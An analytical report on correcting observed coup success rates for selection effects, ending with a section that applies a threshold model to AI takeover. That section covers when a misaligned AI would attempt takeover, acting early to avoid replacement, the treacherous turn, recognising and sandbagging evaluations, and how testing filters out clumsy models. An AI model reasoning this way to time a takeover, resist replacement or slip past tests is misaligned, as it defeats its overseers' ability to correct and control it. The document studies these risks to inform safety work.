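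The best evidence on whether rebels choose good odds comes from Uganda. Larson and Lewis tested whether rebel groups were more likely to start in counties with features that might help or motivate them, including rough terrain, a nearby border, poverty and a single dominant ethnic group. None of these was significantly related to where groups formed, yet only groups that formed in ethnically homogeneous areas became viable. We would expect this pattern if rebels ignored their odds, because they would start as often in bad places as in good ones and fail more often in the bad ones.

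With only 16 groups, however, the test could easily miss a moderate preference for better places. Rebels may also have known that their home district was a poor choice but had no trusted contacts anywhere else. The groups were small and secret, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about the crowds in Kuran's theory.

Forecasts of mass protest are another possible source of evidence. Pinckney and Rezaee Daryakenari note in *When the Levee Breaks* that no earlier model had forecast mainly unarmed uprisings with high accuracy. This fits Kuran's theory but is only weak evidence for it, because organisers may know things that a statistical model doesn't include, such as whether a union is about to strike.

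Some research suggests that rebels and protesters respond to their odds of success. Lewis argues that states with good sources of information in the countryside have few rebellions because potential rebels expect to be caught. Chin, Song and Wright argue in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that protesters are less likely to mobilise against dictators who have personal control of their security forces. But soldiers under such a dictator may also be more willing to shoot. Fear of being shot would keep people at home even if they had no idea whether the uprising would succeed, so a lack of protest doesn't show that they can judge their chances of winning.

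## Correcting an observed success rate

Unrecorded failures, foiled plots and plotters who act only when their odds look good all distort an observed success rate, but the rate can still be useful. To correct it, an analyst can define the probability they want to estimate, list the selection effects that separate it from the data, and adjust for them one at a time, stating the assumption behind each adjustment.

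People tend to skip the first of these steps, although the others depend on it.

| Chance wanted | Who might want it | What to adjust for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success among all attempts | A diplomat who has just heard shooting near the palace | Failed attempts that nobody recorded |
| Success among all plots | An officer whom a colleague has invited to join a plot | The same, plus plots that the police stopped or the plotters dropped |
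| Success if somebody tried a coup in every country every year | A researcher comparing how vulnerable governments are | Unrecorded failures, plus all the years when nobody tried |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete data, recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range of possible answers. A reader who rejects one assumption can then undo that adjustment and keep the rest.

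### Adjusting the Cline Center's figures

The Cline Center lists 880 attempts, of which 472 succeeded, and 281 conspiracies. The diplomat can start from the success rate among attempts, 53.6%. The officer needs the share of all plots that took power:

472 / (880 + 281 × r × (1 + k))

Here r is the share of recorded conspiracies that were real, and k is the number of unrecorded real plots for each recorded real plot. The 880 attempts belong in the denominator because they all began as plots too.

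| Assumption | Real plots that never became attempts | Share of all plots that took power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore plots that never became attempts | 0 | 53.6% |
| All 281 recorded conspiracies were real, and there were no others | 281 | 40.7% |
| Half of the 281 were inventions, and there were no others | about 140 | 46.3% |
| All 281 were real, and one more went unrecorded for each | 562 | 32.7% |
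| All 281 were real, and three more went unrecorded for each | 1,124 | 23.6% |
| All 281 were real, and nine more went unrecorded for each | 2,810 | 12.8% |

Invented plots and unrecorded ones bias the share in opposite directions. If half of the 281 listed plots were invented, but three real plots went unrecorded for each real one on the list, the share would again be 32.7%.

Missing failed attempts change the officer's estimate much less than the diplomat's. If the Cline Center has overlooked 100 of them, the diplomat's rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, drops from 53.6% to 48.2%. The officer's rate, the share of all plots that took power, drops only from 23.6% to 22.4%, assuming three unrecorded plots for each recorded one. The officer's estimate therefore depends mostly on k, which the Cline Center's data don't contain.

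### What could fix the number of unseen plots

Tax authorities have the same problem with undeclared income, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once found a way to measure it. In 1976 it audited a sample of taxpayers without giving the auditors the forms that employers and banks file about the people they pay, then compared the forms with the audit results. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the auditors missed $2.28 of the undeclared income on those forms for every dollar of it they found. For years afterwards, the IRS typically multiplied the undeclared income that auditors found without such forms by 3.28.

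For coups, the closest equivalent to those forms is probably the secret-police archive of a fallen regime. A researcher could count the real plots in the files and check how many of them the Cline Center lists. The files would omit plots the police never discovered, so the researcher would also need memoirs and interviews. Archives also tend to open only after a regime collapses, and its police may have been unusually bad at finding plots or unusually keen to invent them. Lewis did something similar for uprisings by interviewing former rebels, and found that most groups were missing from the standard list.

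Until somebody does this for coups, the best clue is McGowan's work on Africa, which found two to three times as many plots per attempt as the Cline Center did worldwide. If plots were as common everywhere as in his two lists, k would be about 1.3 or 1.9, and the share of plots that took power would be 31% or 28%. The true k could be lower if governments invented many of the plots he counted, or much higher, because he could find only plots that somebody had made public. On this evidence, 30% is a more defensible starting point than 40.7%, and the true figure is more likely to be below 30% than above it.

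Even a k of nine isn't absurd. It would mean about 35 unlaunched plots a year worldwide since 1945. By comparison, one small circle of German officers produced several such plots in six years.

### Why an abandoned plot is not a crushed one

All of these calculations count abandoned plots as failures, the same as plots whose members were executed. This is correct for estimating how often plots lead to power, but it exaggerates the danger of plotting.

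In the earlier example of 1,000 ambitious officers, 100 started plots. Forty of these gave up, the police caught 30, and the other 30 launched coups, 15 of which succeeded. Suppose again that taking power is worth 100, failure is worth −100, and staying put is worth 0. If every plot that doesn't win power counts as a failure, starting one is worth 15 − 85 = −70 on average. If giving up counts the same as staying put, starting a plot is worth 15 − 45 = −30, which is still worse than staying put, but by less than half as much. The real value lies in between, because giving up isn't completely safe. The Gestapo, for example, learned of the 1938 plan six years after the plotters had dropped it.

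Unrecorded plots are probably more likely than recorded ones to have been abandoned, because arrests and trials leave traces. If plotters dropped every plot missing from the Cline Center's list, and the police crushed every conspiracy on it, then 1,161 plots ended in either power or defeat, and 40.7% of those ended in power, whatever k is. A higher k would add only abandoned plots. An officer invited to join a plot should therefore consider both the share of plots that take power and the share that end in punishment. With a k of nine, the same assumptions give 13% and 19%, and the remaining 69% of plots come to nothing.

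Abandoned plots are also hard to count, because an abandoned plot may be an early stage of a later one. A group that calls off its coup three times and succeeds on the fourth try could be recorded as one success in four plots or as one in one.

### If somebody tried a coup in every country-year

The third chance in the table involves a much larger gap in the data, because it depends on how coups that nobody attempted would have turned out. It also depends on who would have led them. For a country like Sweden in 1975, where nobody was going to attempt a coup, it makes most sense to imagine one led by whoever was best placed to do it.

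The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on missing outcomes of this kind. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with what the data imply when one assumes nothing about the missing cases. The numbers here come from Qi (2024), in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, who counts 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in 11,365 country-years. If each attempt had a country-year to itself (in reality a few shared one), people attempted coups in 4.3% of country-years and succeeded 49.9% of the time. The chance of success if somebody had tried in every country-year is then

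4.3% × 49.9% + 95.7% × q

where q is the unknown chance in the country-years when nobody tried. If all of those attempts would have failed, q is zero and the total is 2.2%. If they would all have succeeded, it is 97.8%. The gap between the two bounds is 95.7 percentage points, the same as the share of country-years without an attempt.

More data of the same sort won't narrow this gap, because each new year adds a few attempts and well over 100 countries where nobody tried. Manski distinguishes the gap from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

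To get a single number, many researchers assume that cases are "missing at random", meaning that whether a case is missing is unrelated to its outcome. For coups, q would then equal the observed success rate, and the estimated overall rate would be 49.9%. Anyone who treats that figure as the success rate of coups in general makes this assumption, usually without noticing. Manski thinks it is rarely credible when researchers only observe what people choose to do, and it is especially hard to believe about plotters deciding whether to risk their lives.

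A weaker assumption is that the people who held back had worse odds, on average, than the people who acted. This caps q at the observed rate, so the range becomes 2.2% to 49.9%.

Manski and Molinari (2020) used the same reasoning in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020 only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested, so test results alone were almost no guide to how many had caught the virus. But doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so untested people were presumably less likely than tested people to have it. With that assumption and a rough range for the tests' accuracy, the infection rate in Illinois had to lie between 0.1% and 51.7%. As with coups, the assumption lowered only the top of the range.

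The assumption seems safe for coups on average, though it has exceptions. Some armies could have taken power easily but were content with the government, and some rulers gave in to threats of coups that would probably have succeeded. Other people acted with little chance of success because they expected to be arrested. But the country-years without an attempt include most of the history of the world's stable democracies, and it would take a great many contented armies capable of easily seizing power to outweigh them.

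Applying the assumption separately to each type of regime doesn't help. In Qi's data, the success rate is between 44% and 56% for every type, so the cap for all country-years together is 51%.

Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about how selective plotters are. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) makes such an assumption for the COVID-19 problem by limiting how much infection rates could differ between tested and untested people. For coups, suppose the odds of success for plotters who held back were between one-twentieth and one-half of the odds for those who acted.

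| Assumption about country-years without an attempt | Success rate if somebody tried every time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% to 97.8% |
| Chances no better, on average, than those of people who acted | 2.2% to 49.9% |
| Odds between one-twentieth and one-half of theirs | 6.7% to 34.0% |
| Chances the same as theirs | 49.9% |

The third row looks more useful than the second, but the one-twentieth and the one-half are guesses. Manski calls this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions, the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The selection models described earlier make even stronger assumptions. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, they gave success rates of 26% and 14%, both within the third row's range. Where the estimates fall in that range depends mostly on the assumed bell curves, rather than on any information about coups that nobody tried.

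### Detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation in the late 1980s to estimate the tax evasion that audits miss. The method relies on differences in skill between auditors. Suppose two auditors examine similar sets of tax returns, and one finds undeclared income in 40% of them while the other finds it in 20%. The second auditor has presumably missed at least half of the cases. With enough auditors, a statistical model can estimate each one's skill and how much evasion the best of them would have found across all the returns.

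The method raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. There is some reason to trust the method, because Feinstein's original estimates of undetected income were close to those the IRS was already using from its 1976 study.

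The method uses the best auditor as its benchmark, so it can't count evasion that every auditor misses. It can also overestimate evasion. If some auditors see evasion where there is none, the model may treat their mistakes as skill and adjust everyone else's results upward to match. GAO reports that the IRS can't easily check for this because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

Applying the method to plots would mean treating security services as the auditors, which would be difficult for several reasons. The model typically requires at least 15 cases per auditor, while the Cline Center has 281 conspiracies worldwide over eight decades. The IRS can compare auditors who work on similar returns, but each country has its own security service and its own officers. Comparing successive police chiefs in one country would be fairer, but a feared chief may find few plots because few people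 dare to start one. A chief who invented plots to please the president would appear unusually good at detection, which would inflate the model's estimate of how many plots his honest predecessors missed.

### Inferring choices that nobody saw

Other methods are meant to separate the unseen choices behind an observed event. In accounting fraud, for example, outsiders learn about misconduct only if a firm commits it and somebody catches it, so the observed rate is the unknown rate of misconduct multiplied by the unknown rate of detection. Similarly, a government that exposes a plot in 2% of years might face plots in 4% of years and catch half of them, or face plots in 20% of years and catch a tenth. Because the data alone can't separate the two rates, *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) adds outside beliefs about the likely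 detection rate.

Nieman's strategic probit with partial observability, introduced in *Statistical Analysis of Strategic Interaction with Unobserved Player Actions* (2015), gets its extra information from a theory of how an opposition and a government respond to each other. Researchers have good records of when civil wars began, but usually not of the opposition's earlier decision to rebel or the government's decision to repress it. A year of peace could mean that nobody wanted to rebel, that the opposition expected to lose, or that the government gave way. The researcher specifies who moves first and what each side stands to gain, and the model estimates how likely each unseen choice was. *Strategic Binary Choice Models with Partial Observability* (Nieman 2018) uses a related version to estimate the unseen choices of firms and regulators over pollution.

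This approach suits coups quite well, since officers who expect the police to catch them won't plot. It could in principle separate a country with no discontent from one where everybody is too frightened to act, but only if the researcher gets the order of moves and the payoffs right. A variable that affects only one side also helps a great deal. A cut in army pay gives officers a motive to plot, but it may also affect the police's ability to catch them, because a government that can't pay its soldiers may not be able to pay its informers either.

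Nieman tested both versions on simulated data, where the true choices are known. Such tests show that a method can recover unseen choices when people play the assumed game, but not whether real plotters and leaders play it.

Estimates of how many plots go unseen are also likely to be imprecise. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) analyses 550 firms and estimates that about 14% of frauds went undetected, with a 90% range from 3% to 28%. It identifies the riskiest firms with much more certainty. Its estimate of the undetected share also depends on the assumption that the known frauds are a random sample of all frauds. The equivalent assumption for plots would be that careless conspirators are no easier to catch than careful ones.

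### Mark and recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting again. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. *No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan 2015) applies this method to news coverage, using reports from two news agencies as the two catches.

Suppose one agency reports 60 failed coups, another reports 50, and 30 appear in both lists. The first agency reported 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If it also reported 60% of all failed coups, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100. Together, the agencies reported 80 different coups, so both missed 20.

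Hendrix and Salehyan compared Associated Press and Agence France-Presse coverage of conflict events in Africa, and estimated that the two agencies together reported about 76% of them. If the Cline Center had found only 76% of failed coup attempts, the actual number would be 537 instead of the 408 it recorded, and the success rate among attempts would be 46.8% instead of 53.6%. This correction is probably too large, because Hendrix and Salehyan found that the agencies missed far fewer of the more significant events, and most coup attempts are more newsworthy than a typical strike or protest.

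The method requires that neither source reports events that didn't happen, and that each source is no more likely to cover an event if the other did (Cook, Blas and colleagues 2016, *Two Wrongs Make a Right*). The second condition rarely holds exactly. *Unreported Realities*, an article on media-based data, cites research showing that large and violent events get more coverage, so news agencies tend to miss the same small ones.

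This can make the estimate far too low. If 100 prominent failed coups each have a 90% chance of appearing in a given agency's reports, and 100 obscure ones each have a 10% chance, each agency will report about 100 failures, with about 82 reported by both. The formula then estimates 122 failures in total. Since the agencies reported 118 between them, a researcher would conclude that only four were missing, when the true number is 82.

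Cook and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each source's chance of missing an event depend on measured features, such as the event's distance from the nearest reporter. In the example, analysing the prominent and obscure coups separately would give the right answer on average, though the estimate for the obscure ones would depend on a single coup that both agencies reported. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* that media biases are hard to correct because they vary between sources, places and periods.

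The existing coup lists are poorly suited to this method. Their compilers have copied from one another, so the overlap between two lists is weak evidence of how many events both missed. The Cline Center also removed events with fewer than two sources from its second version, but the calculation requires the events that only one source reported. A researcher would have to go back to the original news archives. Even then, the method could correct only for failed attempts and plots that had some chance of reaching the news, which excludes plots that the plotters never disclosed to anyone.

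### Split-population models

One problem with analyzing every country-year is that it puts Canada and Chad in the same pool. Split-population models try to separate countries that could have a coup from those that are practically immune. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, used them to forecast when leaders would lose or gain power by coup, revolt or other irregular means. There were only 45 such events in about 26,000 country-months between 2001 and 2014.

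If π is the share of countries at risk, and S(t) is the chance that a country at risk goes t years without an event, then the share of all countries that go t years without one is

(1 − π) + π × S(t)

One part of the model uses slow-changing conditions, such as wealth and regime type, to estimate whether a country is at risk. The other uses faster-changing signals, such as protests, to estimate when an event will happen in a country that is at risk. Beger and colleagues delivered their forecasts on 8 May 2014 and put Thailand among the five countries at highest risk, two weeks before the Thai army took power.

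Excluding country-years that were practically immune to coups gives a better denominator for estimating success rates. Suppose 60% of Qi's country-years were practically immune. People then attempted coups in 10.8% of the remaining 4,546, compared with 4.3% of the total. Without any other assumptions, the success rate if someone had attempted a coup in every one of those remaining country-years could be anywhere from 5.4% to 94.6%, which is only slightly narrower than the range without the exclusion.

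The researcher also has to separate countries that are not at risk from those that are at risk but have had no event by chance. Suppose 40% of countries are at risk, and each of these has a 10% chance of an event every year. After 20 years without an event, the chance that a given country is at risk is under 8%. If the yearly chance is only 3%, it is 27%. The long-run data needed to distinguish these cases often don't exist, so the result depends heavily on which background conditions the researcher includes in the model.

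Beger and colleagues were also trying to predict changes of leader, so their events don't include failed coups. A dictatorship whose police had broken up every plot for 30 years would, like Canada, have no events in their data.

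## Applying corrected rates to an AI that weighs its chances

Nobody has a list of attempted takeovers by AI systems, so there is no observed success rate to correct. Some writers on AI safety have drawn evidence, or at least terms, from coups and conquests. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". It argues that a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions, one of which is that companies keep training stronger models until the models could defeat all of humanity combined. An AI that strong would have excellent odds by assumption, so the argument doesn't need a base rate from coups.

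Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes more use of history. It is mainly about people, such as a president or the head of an AI company, who use AI to seize power, and less about AI systems that act for themselves. It mentions over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Powell and Thyne's list has 227 successes for those years, but also 230 failures. Leaving out the failures does little harm because the paper doesn't calculate a probability from the coups. It uses them to show that a few battalions can be enough if the plotters keep other forces from intervening, and that it helps to make success look inevitable.

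Forethought also relies on strategic selection, though not under that name. It suggests that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could remove them. The simple threshold model supports this. With a threshold of 40%, lowering the average chance of success from 20% to 10% cut the share of opportunities taken from 13% to 1%.

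Historical success rates would be a poor guide to coups of this kind, because AI would change which plots go ahead. A plotter whose robots replace soldiers needs to recruit fewer people, so fewer people could inform on him. In the earlier example of 1,000 ambitious officers, 100 started plots, but only 30 launched coups, and 15 of those succeeded. Suppose AI allowed all 100 to go ahead, and the extra 70 each had a 20% chance of success. The number of successful coups would almost double, from 15 to 29, but the success rate would fall from 50% to 29%.

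### The conquistadors and their failures

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is about conquests rather than coups. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, captured ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only slightly better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, so a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

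Kokotajlo denies that the three victories he cites were a lucky few picked from a long run of defeats. No other empire in the Americas was as large as the two that fell, and there was only one Indian Ocean. He also says he began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a third case must exist, and only then found Afonso.

That is a fair test of whether such victories happened more than twice, but a search for conquerors leaves out the people who failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose army Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, though Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan by that year. The last Maya kingdom held out against Spain until 1697. The Spanish won two out of two in the Americas if we count empires, but their success rate would be a good deal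 lower if we counted expeditions.

We can also infer little about Cortés's odds from his decision to invade. His expedition was illegal, and the governor sent Narváez to arrest him, so turning back was dangerous. He had destroyed his ships, which made waiting worse for his men too. Like Idi Amin, he had reason to accept odds that a more secure commander would have refused.

None of this refutes Kokotajlo's conclusion, because one clear example is enough to show that something is possible. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a reposted copy with his later comments, explains that he was arguing against the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Critics replied that smallpox accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo stood by the argument after reading three history books, and disease played no part in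 Afonso's victories. The examples are good evidence against the view he opposed, but they can't show whether a small force's chance of success was 50% or 2%.

People also compare AI systems to a dictator's subjects. Some argue that a ruler should expect rebellion by default, and others reply that most rebellions fail. Both can be true. If each rebellion has a 5% chance of success, a ruler who faces 20 of them has a 64% chance of losing power. A low success rate therefore provides little safety if there are many attempts and one success can't be undone.

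None of these works corrects its cases for selection. The calculations below are this report's own and use invented numbers to apply the threshold model to an AI.

### The chance of trying and the chance of succeeding

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an attempt separately from the chance of success in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe by 2070. Given the earlier steps, he put the chance that some AI systems would seek power in highly damaging ways at 65%. If they did, he gave a 40% chance that the problem would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. The product of all six was about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

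Anyone revising these figures should treat the two steps as linked. If AI systems were more desperate than Carlsmith assumed, they would try more often, but their average attempt would have worse odds.

Suppose an AI has goals that its developers didn't intend, and that a successful takeover is worth V = 100 by those goals. A failed attempt would set it back C = 50, perhaps because its developers would retrain or delete it. The value of waiting, s, is how well its goals would be served if it kept cooperating. As with the plotters, its threshold is (s + C) / (V + C). Its opportunities' chances of success follow the Beta(1, 9) distribution, so they average 10% and most are close to hopeless.

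| The AI's position | Value of waiting | Threshold | Opportunities taken | Attempts that succeed | Opportunities that end in takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable | 40 | 60% | 0.03% | 64% | 0.02% |
| Neutral | 0 | 33% | 2.6% | 40% | 1.0% |
| About to be replaced | −40 | 7% | 54% | 16% | 8.6% |

The comfortable AI has the highest success rate but is by far the least likely to take over at any given opportunity. The AI that expects replacement fails in 84% of its attempts, yet it is about 500 times as likely as the comfortable one to take over at a given opportunity. Someone who judged the danger of the three AIs by their success rates alone would rank them in reverse order.

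These results depend heavily on how good the opportunities are. If the average chance of success rises from 10% to 20% (a Beta(1, 4) distribution), the comfortable AI's risk per opportunity grows about a hundredfold, to 1.7%. The neutral AI's risk grows about ninefold, to 9%, while the risk from the AI facing replacement only slightly more than doubles, to 19%. A comfortable position therefore protects people very well against a weak AI, but much less well against a strong one.

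In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith compares an AI's options for taking power with its best harmless alternative, and argues that the classic case for worrying about AI relies on the assumption that takeover would be very easy. If every opportunity had a 95% chance of success, all three of these AI systems would act immediately. An AI would wait only if waiting were worth more than 92.5 out of 100 to it. When takeover is hard, the choice depends much more on what the AI would lose by trying.

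The value of waiting is also harder to interpret for an AI than for an officer. An officer who loses his post knows he is worse off, but an AI might not mind being replaced by a successor with the same goals. Some systems may have no goals of this kind, in which case the calculation does not apply to them.

### What good judgement does to the risk

A skilled AI might recognise that a coup had no real chance, as a Japanese lieutenant who joined the 1936 coup attempt did not. This would prevent many attempts that would have failed and some that would have succeeded by luck. It would also make the remaining attempts more dangerous.

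The neutral AI has a threshold of 33%. If it can't tell its opportunities apart and knows only that their average chance of success is 10%, it never acts. If it can judge each one perfectly, it acts on 2.6% of them and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, so better judgement raises the risk of a takeover from zero to 1%. For the AI about to be replaced, better judgement lowers the risk. If it can't tell its opportunities apart, it acts every time, because 10% is above its threshold of 7%, and it takes over in 10% of cases. With perfect judgement, it passes up the worst opportunities and takes over in 8.6% of cases.

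The attempts least worth making are those of an AI that unknowingly misjudges its chances. In the earlier example of 1,000 plots, officers who trusted a misleading first impression expected to succeed 60% of the time but succeeded only 40% of the time. An AI with that fault would also fail more often than it expected. Its failures could at least warn people while they could still respond.

A careful AI would give fewer warnings, because its first attempt would be less likely to fail. The first attempt has an 84% chance of failing for the AI about to be replaced, 60% for the neutral one and 36% for the comfortable one. A safety plan that relies on a failed attempt coming first would probably work worst against the most patient systems.

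The failure rate of human plotters therefore doesn't put a ceiling on an AI's chance of success. Unlike many plotters, an AI might have good information and no need to hurry. But it might also judge its first attempt badly, since nobody has practised a takeover. Students in the coordination games became good at predicting one another only after many rounds with feedback. An AI that learned about coups mainly from famous accounts might also be overconfident, for the same reason as junior officers.

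### Waiting for better odds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the patient case, which he called the treacherous turn. He argued that an AI with bad goals would have reason to cooperate while it was weak, and would turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. In the threshold model, the AI's chance of success rises as it gains abilities, and it behaves well in the meantime as part of its plan.

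As with coups, an AI whose chances rise smoothly will succeed at about the rate it sets as its minimum for acting. But a new model or deployment could raise an AI's chances from very poor to very good in a single step, and its success rate would then be much higher than that minimum.

The value of waiting depends on how likely the AI is to be replaced first. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success today and would have a 70% chance next year. With V at 100 and C at 50, acting now is worth 0.5 × 150 − 50 = 25, and acting next year would be worth 55. If there is a 30% chance that its developers replace it before then, and replacement is worth zero to it, waiting is worth 0.7 × 55 = 38.5, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth only 22, so it acts now. Frequent replacement therefore gives an AI of this kind a reason to act early and at worse odds, much as the approaching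 promotions council reportedly did for the coup plotters in Turkey in 2016.

Patience also changes which of the three AI systems is most dangerous in the long run. Suppose an AI meets a series of unrelated opportunities but gets only one attempt, because people would shut it down after a failure. The table shows the chance that it has taken over by the end of the series.

| The AI's position | 1 opportunity | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
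| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 15% | 59% |
| Neutral | 1.0% | 9% | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| About to be replaced | 8.6% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The AI that is about to be replaced wastes its one attempt early, on poor odds. After about 20 opportunities, the neutral AI has a higher cumulative chance of success, and after nearly 4,000, the comfortable AI has the highest of the three. The comfortable AI therefore poses a low risk per opportunity, but that risk could still add up to a large one over thousands of opportunities.

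This table probably overstates the danger from patience, since people could use the extra time to improve their defences. It also keeps the value of waiting fixed, although an AI that expected thousands of further chances would wait for better odds than these. And an AI that really was about to be replaced might get one or two opportunities rather than 100.

### Paying an AI to wait

If a comfortable AI takes fewer risks, developers could try to make it more comfortable. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a similar approach, offering payment to AI systems that have bad goals but are still too weak to be likely to take over. In return, the systems would reveal their goals or do useful safety work.

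In the model, a deal made early, while the AI's chance of success is low, can offer it less. An attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 × 150 − 50 = −35 to the AI, so it won't make the attempt even if it is offered nothing. At a 50% chance, an offer worth 25 is enough to prevent an attempt. At 90%, the offer must be worth 85, which is most of what the AI would gain by ruling.

As with rulers and plotters, the two sides have trouble trusting each other. An AI can't go to court to enforce a developer's promise, and it may suspect that the offer is a test. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that developers should therefore build a reputation for telling AI systems the truth in certain settings. The developer, in turn, can't easily tell whether an AI that accepts a deal means to keep it.

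Like Fearon's credible threats, deals could also look like a failure if people judged them by the success rate of attempts instead of the risk per opportunity. Moving an AI from the bottom row of the first table to the top would cut the risk per opportunity by a factor of about 500, but the success rate of any attempts that still occurred would quadruple, from 16% to 64%.

### What a clean record shows

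Suppose a developer thinks the comfortable, neutral and desperate cases are equally likely, and then gives its AI 100 realistic opportunities to take power. The AI takes none of them. A desperate AI would almost certainly have taken at least one, and a neutral AI would have had only a 7% chance of taking none. The developer should now be about 93% confident that the AI is comfortable.

That confidence isn't warranted if the AI can recognise tests. An attempt in a test can't succeed, so even a desperate AI would have no reason to make one if it recognised the test. If the AI saw through 90 of the 100 tests, only the other ten count as evidence. Ten are still enough to rule out the desperate case, but the developer should be only 56% confident that the AI is comfortable and 44% confident that it is neutral.

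Models could do some of this by 2025. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that the best models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models have become far more capable since then, so developers can't safely assume that their tests go unnoticed. Forethought suggests that a model secretly loyal to one person might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. Outsiders would then misread its intentions and underestimate its chances of success.

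Even a perfectly disguised test shows only how the AI behaves at the odds it was offered. If none of the 100 opportunities seemed to have more than a 30% chance of success, the neutral AI would have refused them all, just as the comfortable one did. The neutral AI's behaviour could change as soon as it saw better odds, with no change in its goals.

Testing also acts as a detection filter, much like the secret police. Suppose 100 models have bad goals. Eighty are clumsy, with a 5% chance of succeeding at a takeover, and 20 are skilled, with a 40% chance. If all of them tried, 12 would succeed. Tests catch 90% of the clumsy models and 20% of the skilled ones, which leaves 8 clumsy and 16 skilled. If all of these tried, about seven would succeed. The tests have prevented almost half of the takeovers, but the average chance of success among the remaining models has risen from 12% to 28%. A developer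 who caught many clumsy attempts in testing would therefore be wrong to conclude that its models were bad at takeovers, just as a president would be wrong to judge all plotters by the ones his police had arrested.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Coups often succeed because soldiers switch sides or decline to fight. The officers Singh interviewed mostly wanted to back the winner, which was fairly safe because the new president would still need an army. An AI might find it harder to win soldiers over, since people would have less reason to expect a good life under it. Forethought says mature democracies rarely even have coup attempts because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to be loyal too. The same expectations could work against an AI.

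But an AI might not have to ask for anyone's open support. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become the real rulers. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops in the final assault on the Aztec capital and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom presumably thought they were fighting for themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that most officers use for advice, and it tells them all at once that the coup has won. If Singh is right about how officers decide, that message could matter more than the number of troops. Robots could also remove the need to persuade soldiers, in which case the record of human coups would be of very little use in estimating the odds.

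Keeping a plot secret might be easier or harder for an AI than for a colonel. Copies of one model may be less likely to betray each other than 20 officers are, but nobody knows whether some copies would leak the plot or defect, and developers can read much of what the copies write.

A coup also takes over only one state, and foreign armies usually stay out of it. An AI that seized one country would still face the others. If it had to win five independent contests with a 50% chance in each, it would succeed about 3% of the time. But the contests would affect one another. Forethought argues that whoever took over the country with the most advanced AI might be able to dominate the rest of the world, in which case almost only the first contest would matter. The AI's overall chance could then be anywhere from 3% to almost 50%, even without considering uncertainty about the 50% estimate.

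The datasets also set a much lower bar for success than a lasting takeover. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if it holds power for a week. Holding power for good is harder for people because allies quarrel and rulers grow old. Forethought thinks coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, so a coup that survives its first week might be more likely to last than past juntas were.

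There is also less data for correcting an AI's success rate. For coups, the record of attempts capped the corrected rate at 49.9%, assuming that people who held back had worse odds. AI has no comparable record, so the same assumption leaves the range at 0% to 100%. An analyst could apply the 49.9% cap to AI, but only by assuming that an AI that chose its moment would do no better, on average, than the people who have attempted coups since 1950.
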